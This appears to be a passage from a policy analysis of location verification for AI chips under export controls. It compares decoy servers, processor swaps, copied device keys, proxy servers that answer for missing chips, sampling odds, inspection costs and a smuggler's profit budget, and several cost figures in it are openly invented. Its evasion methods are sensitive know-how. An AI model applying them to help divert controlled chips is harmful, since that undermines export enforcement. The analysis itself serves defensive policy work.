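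| Left at the declared site | Label check | Power-on test | Signed challenge to the missing chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-working replica with a moved label | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Server with cheaper working GPUs and a moved label | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Another genuine GPU of the same model with a moved label | Passes | Passes | Fails, because its key is different |
| The missing chip's identity component, if it is separate from the processor | Fails unless mounted in a replica | Passes only if the replica runs | Passes |
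| Small computer with a copied key | Fails unless hidden in a replica | Passes only if the replica runs | Passes |

An evader who faces both an inspector and a landmark server therefore has to pass two different checks. To hide 900 missing GPUs, the evader would need 113 convincing eight-GPU decoy servers for the inspection and 900 copied keys for the landmark server's check.

### The rack, the board and the processor

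A label can belong to a rack, a server, a circuit board or a processor, and each can move without the others. Repair companies in China already move processors between boards. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) relays a Reuters report that around a dozen small companies repair advanced Nvidia chips, and that two firms in Shenzhen mainly repair H100s. One company services up to 500 chips a month and has a test area with 256 servers, according to The Decoder's *Reuters says at least a dozen Shenzhen firms repair banned Nvidia H100*.

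For Gamers Nexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025), journalists visited shops that salvage parts from dead boards and build cards with more memory than Nvidia's own versions. They met a technician who considered it routine to remove a GPU from its board and replace the solder balls that connect it. They also spoke to a buyer in the United States who strips video cards and sends only the processors to Chinese companies.

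The practice may now be industrial in scale. Fox and Lion's *Chinese Factories Convert RTX 5090 Graphics Cards for AI* (2026) summarises a Tom's Hardware story about a leaked video in which workshops move processors and memory from gaming cards to boards designed for servers. The story's estimate of thousands of cards a day is based on that footage. The evidence is stronger for gaming cards than for the H100, whose processor and main memory share one large package. H100 repairs are well documented, but public reports seldom specify which repairs involve removing the package.

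A smuggler who can remove a server's processor could put a dead or cheaper one in its place and leave the server behind as a decoy. The rack tag, serial number and board would all be genuine, so an inspector might miss the swap even after opening the case. Tom's Hardware's *Scam Nvidia RTX 4090 uses a relabeled RTX 3080 Ti GPU* describes a forged card whose processor was a relabelled, less capable model. Tom's Hardware's *Buyer pays $350 for broken RTX 4090 project* describes another fraud, in which a supposedly broken card had a realistic fake processor on a dummy board. An inspector has an advantage over that buyer, who expected the card not to work.

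Nvidia fuses its device key into the processor, so the genuine board left in Malaysia could not sign for the missing chip. Avellar and Grunewald, however, propose storing each chip's secret key in "a trusted platform module (TPM) or similar solution". If that module sat beside the GPU on the board, an evader could remove it and keep it in Malaysia, connected to a small computer that passed it the landmark's challenges. In this identity transplant, one piece of hardware would present the identity of another, producing fast, valid replies without anyone extracting a key.

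Honest repairs complicate the registry too. A board repaired with a replacement processor keeps its old serial number but has a new key. Unless the repairer reports the change, the owner will fail the next signed check. A registry that tracked only boards would not detect the change.

### Decoy fleets

If a verifier only counts GPUs, real GPUs can serve as decoys for missing ones. Suppose a smuggler's five front companies each declare 1,000 GPUs at a different site in Malaysia, and an inspector visits one site a week to count the working GPUs. The smuggler could keep 1,000 GPUs in the country, truck them to each site ahead of the inspector, and send the other 4,000 to China. The inspector could expose this by visiting all five sites on the same day, or by recording each GPU's public key, since the same 1,000 keys would turn up every week.

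Sampling leaves another opening, because an inspector rarely has time to test everything. If an owner has declared 1,000 chips and 100 are missing, the chance that 30 chips picked at random from the registry include at least one missing chip is

1 − (900/1000 × 899/999 × … × 871/971) ≈ 96%

Each fraction is the chance that the next chip picked is present, given that all the earlier ones were. With only 10 chips missing, the chance falls to 26%.

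| Chips tested, out of 1,000 | Chance of finding a gap if 10 are missing | Chance of finding a gap if 100 are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 30 | 26% | 96% |
| 100 | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 260 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

The chance of detecting missing chips depends mostly on the share that is missing, not the size of the fleet. If 10,000 chips were missing from a fleet of 100,000, a sample of 30 would find at least one missing chip about 96% of the time. Small thefts are harder to find, but repeated samples help. If 10 of the 1,000 chips were missing, twelve monthly samples of 30 would find at least one missing chip about 97% of the time, though possibly after the chips had been in China for most of a year.

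These figures assume that the test always recognises a decoy. Suppose an inspector reads only labels, and a decoy passes nine times in ten. With 100 chips missing, 30 tests would then expose the fraud only about 26% of the time, the same as if 10 chips were missing and the test caught every decoy. Improving the test can therefore raise the chance of detection more than enlarging the sample.

The inspector also has to pick chips from the registry and ask to see them. An inspector who instead tests 30 of the machines on display will never select a missing chip, so an owner could leave the racks half empty, without even using decoys, and still pass.

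Chips also tend to disappear a whole server at a time. Suppose the 1,000 GPUs are in 125 servers and 13 servers are missing. An inspector who saved effort by testing all eight GPUs in each of four randomly chosen servers would check 32 chips but discover a missing server only 36% of the time. Testing one GPU in each of 30 randomly chosen servers would discover one about 98% of the time.

A landmark server can challenge every chip that is switched on and connected, so it doesn't need to sample. Sampling matters for stored or isolated chips and for inspectors checking the landmark's results.

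### Inspecting in person

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective but intrusive, and too costly to use routinely. Under their proposal, the company submits an inventory, a map of the racks and the names of its representatives in advance. Inspectors then check a random sample of serial numbers against the records. Because of the Super Micro case, inspectors would also verify the representatives' credentials, look for tampered stickers and physically probe equipment to see whether it works. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number first, then confirming the results through attestation by a powered-on chip.

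That last step deserves more weight than they give it. The high rating seems too generous for an inspection that checks only labels, and inspectors can check little else on a boxed server in a warehouse. They would have to unpack the servers they chose and find somewhere to run them. Thirty GPUs picked at random from 125 servers would be spread over about 27 of them.

A replica with a small computer and a copied key inside would sign a challenge correctly. An inspector in the room could also disconnect it from every network and give it a demanding calculation that only a real GPU could finish in time. This test would not work for a landmark, because the landmark would have to send the calculation over the internet, and the proxy could forward it to China.

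Advance notice helps the owner deceive inspectors, because preparing thousands of replicas or bringing real servers back takes time. Unannounced visits make both harder, but they are more difficult to arrange in a country whose government must first agree to the inspection.

### Inspecting by video

Video is cheaper, and Avellar and Grunewald rate it as moderately effective. They describe using fixed cameras to show the servers during live sessions or monitor them continuously, or having an employee carry a camera around while an auditor gives directions.

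They worry most about AI-generated video replacing the real feed. To counter it, they propose encrypted streams controlled by the auditor, cameras with their own identity certificates, and unpredictable requests, such as to hold up a code or open a particular rack. Fixed cameras would watch one another, and laser scanners, in a system borrowed from nuclear inspections, could detect movement across a boundary around the equipment.

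An evader could still show the auditor a convincing physical fake. A certified camera would accurately transmit images of a replica with the right sticker, and an employee could hold up the auditor's code in front of the replica.

An evader might also film the real servers in the wrong country, for example in a data centre in Shenzhen, where every serial number would be correct and every machine would run. Avellar and Grunewald propose that staff show the outside of the building and that the video include the camera's location, but an owner might prepare a lookalike entrance and feed the camera false satellite signals. Timed challenges during the session would close this gap.

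### Asking for the chip

The most direct test is to examine the chip itself. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random from a registry and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. BIS could lend replacements from a reserve stock while staff examined the originals. The method is new to export control, and they rate it highly effective. They suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, because each office would need secure storage and trained staff.

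An owner who is asked for a missing chip has three ways to respond without admitting the loss.

One workaround is to bring the chip back. A flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a courier might manage the trip within 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald would require a recognised shipping company, whose records show where it collected the parcel, but the courier could carry the chip into Malaysia and hand it to the company there. A 24-hour deadline would make this harder, as would asking for 30 chips at once, but even the shorter deadline might not prevent it near a land border.

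The owner could instead send a different chip marked with the missing chip's serial number, or a replica. Avellar and Grunewald want staff to learn to recognise both. Staff would do better to connect the chip to a test machine and check its signature, which would expose either at once.

A dead chip is harder to verify because it cannot sign. The owner could buy a broken H100 from a repair shop, attach the right label and say that the original had failed. Staff could not tell from the outside whether it was the same processor. They could send it to Nvidia, if the company can still read an identifier from a damaged chip, or record it as unverified and track how often the owner reports dead chips. At the replacement rate in the American supercomputing study, an honest owner of 1,000 chips would lose four or five a year, so three dead chips among 30 requested at random would be very hard to explain.

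## Cost estimates: what protection costs against each class of attacker

Basic location verification would cost about $10 per chip, according to the lowest published estimate. Protection against an evader who can copy device keys would cost more, but few reliable public figures exist for it.

### What the software and landmarks cost

In 2024 IAPS estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The estimate covers software for existing chips and the landmark network. At that price, it is very unlikely to include inspectors, investigations of false alarms or new hardware.

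The budget is tight even for the landmarks. If "several years" means four and the system has 40 landmarks, $1 million allows about $520 a month for each one, which must also cover its share of staff costs. That would be enough to rent a server but would leave little for guarding it.

CSET concluded in September 2026 that location verification would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost". R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) cites CSET's report as estimating that 39 to 500 landmarks are needed. At $520 a month each, 39 landmarks would cost just under $1 million over four years, and 500 about $12.5 million. The number of landmarks alone could account for much of the difference between the two assessments.

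Those totals come to about $10 and $125 per chip when spread over the 100,000 GPUs that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers. Nvidia gives the tool away, so its price doesn't indicate what it costs to run.

Following up alarms could cost more than timing the replies. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips, about 500 honest chips failed every check because their sites had slow connections. If those chips were at ten sites and an inspector visited each site monthly at $10,000 a visit, the visits would cost $1.2 million a year. Adding a few landmarks near those sites would be cheaper.

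### Signing in software, firmware or hardware

The cost also depends on which component signs the reply. According to R Street Institute, CSET compared signing in software, firmware and dedicated hardware. Software is the cheapest and least secure option. Dedicated hardware is the most secure, but it can't be added to chips that are already deployed. CSET recommends firmware as a compromise.

Firmware suits export control because Nvidia could write it once and distribute it to every compatible chip. Most of the cost would be in development and testing, so the cost per chip would fall as the number of chips grew. But some chips under export controls lack the protected environment it needs, and owners of the rest would have to install the update.

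Firmware signing stops the host from answering the timed challenge itself, as long as the GPU signs within the time limit. It doesn't make the device key harder to extract.

### Enclosures and redesigned chips

A tamper-resistant enclosure is a case that detects attempts to open it. Banks already use small devices with such enclosures to protect their signing keys. Typically, a mesh of fine wires surrounds the electronics, and cutting or drilling through it breaks a circuit, which makes the device erase its keys. A battery keeps the sensors working when the main power is off.

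Enclosing an AI server is harder. An eight-GPU server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so its case has to let through a lot of air or liquid without leaving an opening for a probe. A fleet of 10,000 GPUs would also need about 45 replaced a year, at the replacement rate in the American supercomputing study. If each repair meant opening a separate eight-GPU enclosure and erasing all its keys, about 360 chips a year would have to enrol again.

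An enclosure fitted to a server already in use can't undo an earlier theft of the server's keys. Nvidia permanently fuses the device key into the GPU, so the enclosure would need its own key and a way to detect when a GPU is removed. Someone independent of the owner would have to install the enclosure.

A redesigned chip could build the protection into the processor. It might generate its own key, guard it with tamper sensors, and take a fixed time to sign so that the landmark could safely subtract that delay. The *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposal describes secure hardware with uses beyond location checks, so its full cost shouldn't be assigned to location verification alone. New circuits would probably take several years to reach customers, because designers settle most of a chip's layout long before production.

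Enclosures and redesigned chips of this kind have no established market price. The table therefore uses invented hardware costs and compares them with a chip price of $30,000.

| Protection | Assumed total or unit cost | Cost per chip | Share of chip price | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 landmarks for four years | $1 million over 100,000 chips | $10 | 0.03% | IAPS's upper figure |
| 500 landmarks for four years | $12.5 million over 100,000 chips | $125 | 0.4% | Scaled up from IAPS |
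| Security module beside each GPU | $50 each, including fitting | $50 | 0.2% | Invented |
| Tamper-resistant enclosure | $4,000 per eight-GPU server | $500 | 1.7% | Invented |
| Redesigned chip | $200 million over 1 million chips | $200 | 0.7% | Invented |

The cost of a redesign per chip depends heavily on how many chips share it. The same $200 million spread across 100,000 chips would add $2,000 to each, or 6.7% of the price.

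Protection that adds only a small percentage to a chip's price can still be poor value if honest buyers purchase nearly all the chips. Suppose Nvidia put a $500 enclosure around each of a million chips, and smugglers would otherwise have diverted 10,000 of them. Even if the enclosures prevented every diversion, they would cost $50,000 per diversion prevented, which is more than the price of the chip. If Nvidia enclosed only 100,000 chips for high-risk buyers, and these included all 10,000 that would have been diverted, the cost would fall to $5,000 per diversion prevented.

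### The cheapest adequate defence

The table applies these costs to the three attacker classes. It splits the covertly adversarial class in two because the adequate defences depend on whether the attacker can copy device keys.

| Attacker | Attacks within reach | Cheapest adequate defence | Cost | Lead time | Can it protect chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Careless resale, false paperwork, misleading internet address | Basic timing software and a registry | About $10 per chip, excluding the registry | About one year | Yes, if the owner installs it |
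| Covertly adversarial, without copied keys | Relay, private fibre, host that answers for the GPU, decoys, false excuses | GPU signature within a tight time limit, registry of public keys, inspections after alarms | "Feasible but non-trivial" (CSET) | About one year for timing; uncertain for new firmware | Some, depending on the model |
| Covertly adversarial, with copied keys | Proxy that answers for every missing chip | Surprise inspections that test the chips, with better key protection in later models | Inspection costs depend on the number of sites; no reliable price for the hardware | Inspections could start within a year; hardware probably takes several | Inspections can; a redesign can't |
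| Openly adversarial | All of the above, plus attacks on landmarks, factories and signing keys | None demonstrated; refusing the sale is safer | Lost sales | Immediate | No |

The one-year figure comes from Avellar and Grunewald, who selected methods that BIS or companies could implement in about a year. It isn't a forecast that a secure version will be ready by then.

Judging by public cases, export enforcement officials have so far mostly encountered the attackers in the second row. None of those cases involved a copied GPU key. If someone published a cheap way to extract keys, the third row would quickly become more important, and defenders would have to rely on site visits until new hardware arrived.

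### One evader's budget for 1,000 chips

How much evasion a smuggler can afford depends on the premium, the amount by which a chip's price in China exceeds what the smuggler paid. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, reported that prices for AI chips in China had risen dramatically, but there is no reliable public figure for today's premium. The budget below uses these invented assumptions:

- The smuggler buys 1,000 GPUs in 125 servers for $30,000 per GPU and resells them for $45,000, a premium of $15,000.
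- A front company, shipping and middlemen cost $2 million in total.
- Finding a way to copy device keys costs $2 million, including laboratory equipment.
- If keys are easy to copy, each attempt costs $100 and succeeds 99% of the time. If they are hard to copy, each attempt costs $2,000 and succeeds 80% of the time. Every failure ruins a chip.
- A server to answer challenges from the declared site costs $100,000, and the 125 decoys for inspectors cost $8,000 each.

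The first column below applies to a badly designed check in which the host can answer the timed pings. The other two columns apply to a check in which the GPU has to sign them.

| Item, in millions of dollars | Host can answer | Keys are easy to copy | Keys are hard to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front company, shipping and middlemen | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Finding a way to copy keys | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
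| Attempts on individual chips | 0 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Ruined chips | 0 | 0.3 | 7.5 |
| Server at the declared site | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Decoys | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **Total cost** | **3.1** | **5.5** | **15.1** |
| Premium on 1,000 chips | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| **Profit or loss** | **+11.9** | **+9.5** | **−0.1** |

Requiring the GPU to sign adds $2.4 million to the smuggler's costs, which is useful but far from prohibitive. Making the keys hard to copy adds another $9.6 million, mostly in ruined chips. On these figures, physical protection deters the smuggler more than a more accurate landmark network could.

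The result is sensitive to the premium. At $5,000 per chip, only the smuggler facing the badly designed check makes money, while at $30,000 all three do. The smuggler also pays for the research only once, so a second batch of 1,000 chips with hard-to-copy keys would make a profit of $1.9 million.

A smuggler may also find it cheaper to let the checks fail and start another front company than to evade detection. In the earlier example, the front company received 500 chips a month and diverted 2,000 before the first alarm. If replacing it cost $1 million, that would be $500 per diverted chip. Copying keys, running the proxy and preparing decoys would cost $3,500 per chip, even if the keys were easy to copy.

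Exporters could change that by limiting how many chips they sell to a new buyer until the first ones check in. Abandoning the company would cost $2,000 per chip with a limit of 500 chips, and $20,000 per chip with a limit of 50, which would wipe out the premium. Such a limit needs no new hardware, though it would annoy honest start-ups that want a large cluster quickly.

These calculations apply to smugglers who resell chips for profit. A government that wants chips for a military project may accept a loss on every one.

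### The case that imperfect checks are worthwhile

Avellar and Grunewald rate delay-based checks "High" for effectiveness, the same as on-site inspections and requests to return randomly chosen chips. Of the three, they class only delay-based checks as not invasive. They consider a method valuable if it makes evasion more costly, and they don't claim that smugglers can't beat delay-based checks. They would use these checks first, followed by video or physical inspections when something looks wrong.

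This argument is strong when the agency doing the checking is small. The administration requested $450 million for all of BIS's work in fiscal year 2027. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. At the assumed premium of $15,000 per chip, those chips would have brought in $6.75 billion, 15 times BIS's requested annual budget. BIS can't inspect every site, so a cheap way of choosing which ones to visit could be valuable even if it missed many smugglers.

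Bloomberg's reporting, as Epoch AI summarises it, suggests that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has tens of thousands fewer Nvidia chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia would continue to investigate. With a sound registry and enrolled chips, timed challenges could show within days how many chips were responding from Malaysia, so inspectors would need to look only for the rest.

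The "High" rating is still generous for a method that BIS has not yet used and that can't check chips in transit or storage. The rating fits a system with GPU signatures, short check-in intervals and prompt inspections much better than one where the host answers pings.

### CSET's more cautious assessment

CSET also favours timed checks supplemented by physical inspections, but is less confident about their net value. It expects them to generate leads and impose costs on smugglers, but warns of "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. It offers its findings to help policymakers decide whether to adopt such checks.

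Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the report, told Tavenner that CSET judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only two of the five categories it reviewed, physical inspections and timed checks, contained a method that currently met all four criteria. CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of these two categories. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than timed checks in any scenario.

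That result makes sense when smugglers can't defeat the timing checks, since a landmark can check thousands of chips for little more than the cost of checking one, while inspectors have to travel to every site. But if an evader had copied all the keys, timing checks would detect no missing chips, and an inspection that found even one would be better value. None of the simulated scenarios can therefore have included an evader with all the keys. The simulations support timing as the cheaper method for routine use, but they don't show that it would still be cheaper after an evader had extracted the keys.

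CSET disagrees more sharply with Avellar and Grunewald about asking owners to mail in their chips, because it found that mail-in inspections aren't secure enough. BIS could settle much of this disagreement with a trial in which an independent team submits substitutes, relabelled chips and dead processors, and BIS counts how many its staff catch.

There is no comparable test for deterrence. Feldgoise said in Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) that location tracking could be an effective deterrent. In the 2026 interview, he still expected the added costs to deter some smuggling, but called the amount "unknowable". A fall in detected smuggling after the checks began could mean that smuggling had decreased or that smugglers had become better at hiding it.

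CSET would at first let companies choose any method that meets all four criteria, and have BIS decide later whether to require a particular one. This makes sense while there is so little evidence. But companies may choose the cheapest method that qualifies, so the security criterion has to cover attacks by the chip's owner as well as outsiders.

### Objections about feasibility and evasion

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage and a Risk* argues that real-time tracking is infeasible at scale because chips sit inside servers in complex and often opaque data centres. It adds that location means little without context, since a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

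The objection about context is the stronger of the two. A timed reply can't show who is renting a chip, so location checks can't replace rules on remote access. But they can establish that a chip is outside China without mapping the inside of a data centre. According to Voltgrid News, CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to identify a building but enough to tell whether a chip is in Singapore or Shenzhen.

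The industry's public and private positions are also hard to reconcile. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, notes that the private acknowledgement Representative Foster described goes further than anything Nvidia has said in public. Both positions could be true if Nvidia meant that it could build the feature and the industry association doubted that the feature would work reliably on every company's chips. Fleet Intelligence's 100,000 GPUs show that collecting data at scale is feasible, but not that the data would withstand tampering by a hostile owner.

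R Street Institute says smugglers could defeat the checks by putting chips where the location estimate is ambiguous, manipulating network delays, or flooding the landmarks with traffic until they stop working. If the verifier requires a fast reply, all three attacks can lead to a failed check instead of a false location being accepted. However, a flood of traffic could then make thousands of chips that are where they should be fail at once, and the verifier would be under pressure to relax the rule. Spare landmarks would reduce this risk but add to the cost.

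Ambiguous places are harder to handle, because a strict limit near a border will fail some honest owners however well the landmarks work. Inspections may be better there. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* similarly concludes that the best approach varies with the place and the precision needed. It describes an alternative in which neighbouring systems regularly confirm that they are still together, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group. That might catch the theft of a few servers, but not a front company that diverts an entire shipment, because those systems would stay together.

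### Objections about security and trade

R Street Institute considers the security risk of location checks more serious than the possibility of evasion. Companies use the GPU's protected environment to keep data from the machine's operator. R Street believes that adding a communication path for location checks would create a new vulnerability and defeat that purpose. The landmark network would be another target because it would connect to every chip it tracked.

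A location check doesn't have to give the landmark access to anyone's data. GPUs already sign attestation reports that their hosts pass on, and they could sign one more random number in much the same way. The risk is that a mistake in new firmware that can use the device key might affect every chip that installs the update. A signing function that accepts only a short number of fixed length would be easier to check than a general network service. To settle how large the risk is, independent researchers would need to test the actual code, which Nvidia has so far kept mostly closed.

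The Chip Security Act's clause against kill switches can't prevent accidental flaws of this kind. The wording that the CAIS Action Fund quotes also rules out requiring a "geofencing mechanism", so BIS could not use the bill to disable chips that fail a location check.

John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Marketplace that mandatory tracking could backfire if the goal is to preserve American supremacy in AI. Foreign buyers could, for example, switch to a supplier that doesn't track its chips. The effect would depend on how good the alternatives were. While American chips remain clearly better and in short supply, most buyers will probably accept a check that costs $10 and doesn't expose their data, but they might not accept one that costs thousands of dollars or gives a foreign government influence over their data centre.

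### Disagreements about facts and about tolerance

Tests could establish the facts at issue in several of these disputes. Researchers could measure how many honest chips fail a given time limit in Malaysia, how much a chip's signing time varies, what it costs to copy a device key, and whether new firmware exposes private data. Better evidence would also narrow the dispute over scale. Marketplace reported that in 2025 Nvidia called building big data centres on stolen chips technically and economically infeasible. Huang has since conceded that smuggling occurs, but his concession doesn't establish what share of smuggled chips ends up in large clusters.

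People could agree on all of those facts and still disagree about whether the checks were good enough. Suppose location verification would have stopped 60% of the estimated 450,000 smuggled chips, so that 180,000 still reached China. Tavenner equates the full total to one or two leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026, so the remaining chips would equal somewhat less than one. An official who wants to slow the overall growth of Chinese computing power would see this as a major success, but it could be a complete failure for one who wants to stop a particular military laboratory from getting 10,000 chips.

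In 2023, CNAS asked, "How many smuggled AI chips are too many?" The Chip Security Act doesn't give a number. The committee's version, which Rehman quotes, calls for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable" and leaves the choice of mechanism to the Commerce Department. The department would therefore also have to decide how many false alarms are acceptable, since a stricter time limit or a shorter check-in interval catches more smugglers but also flags more honest owners.
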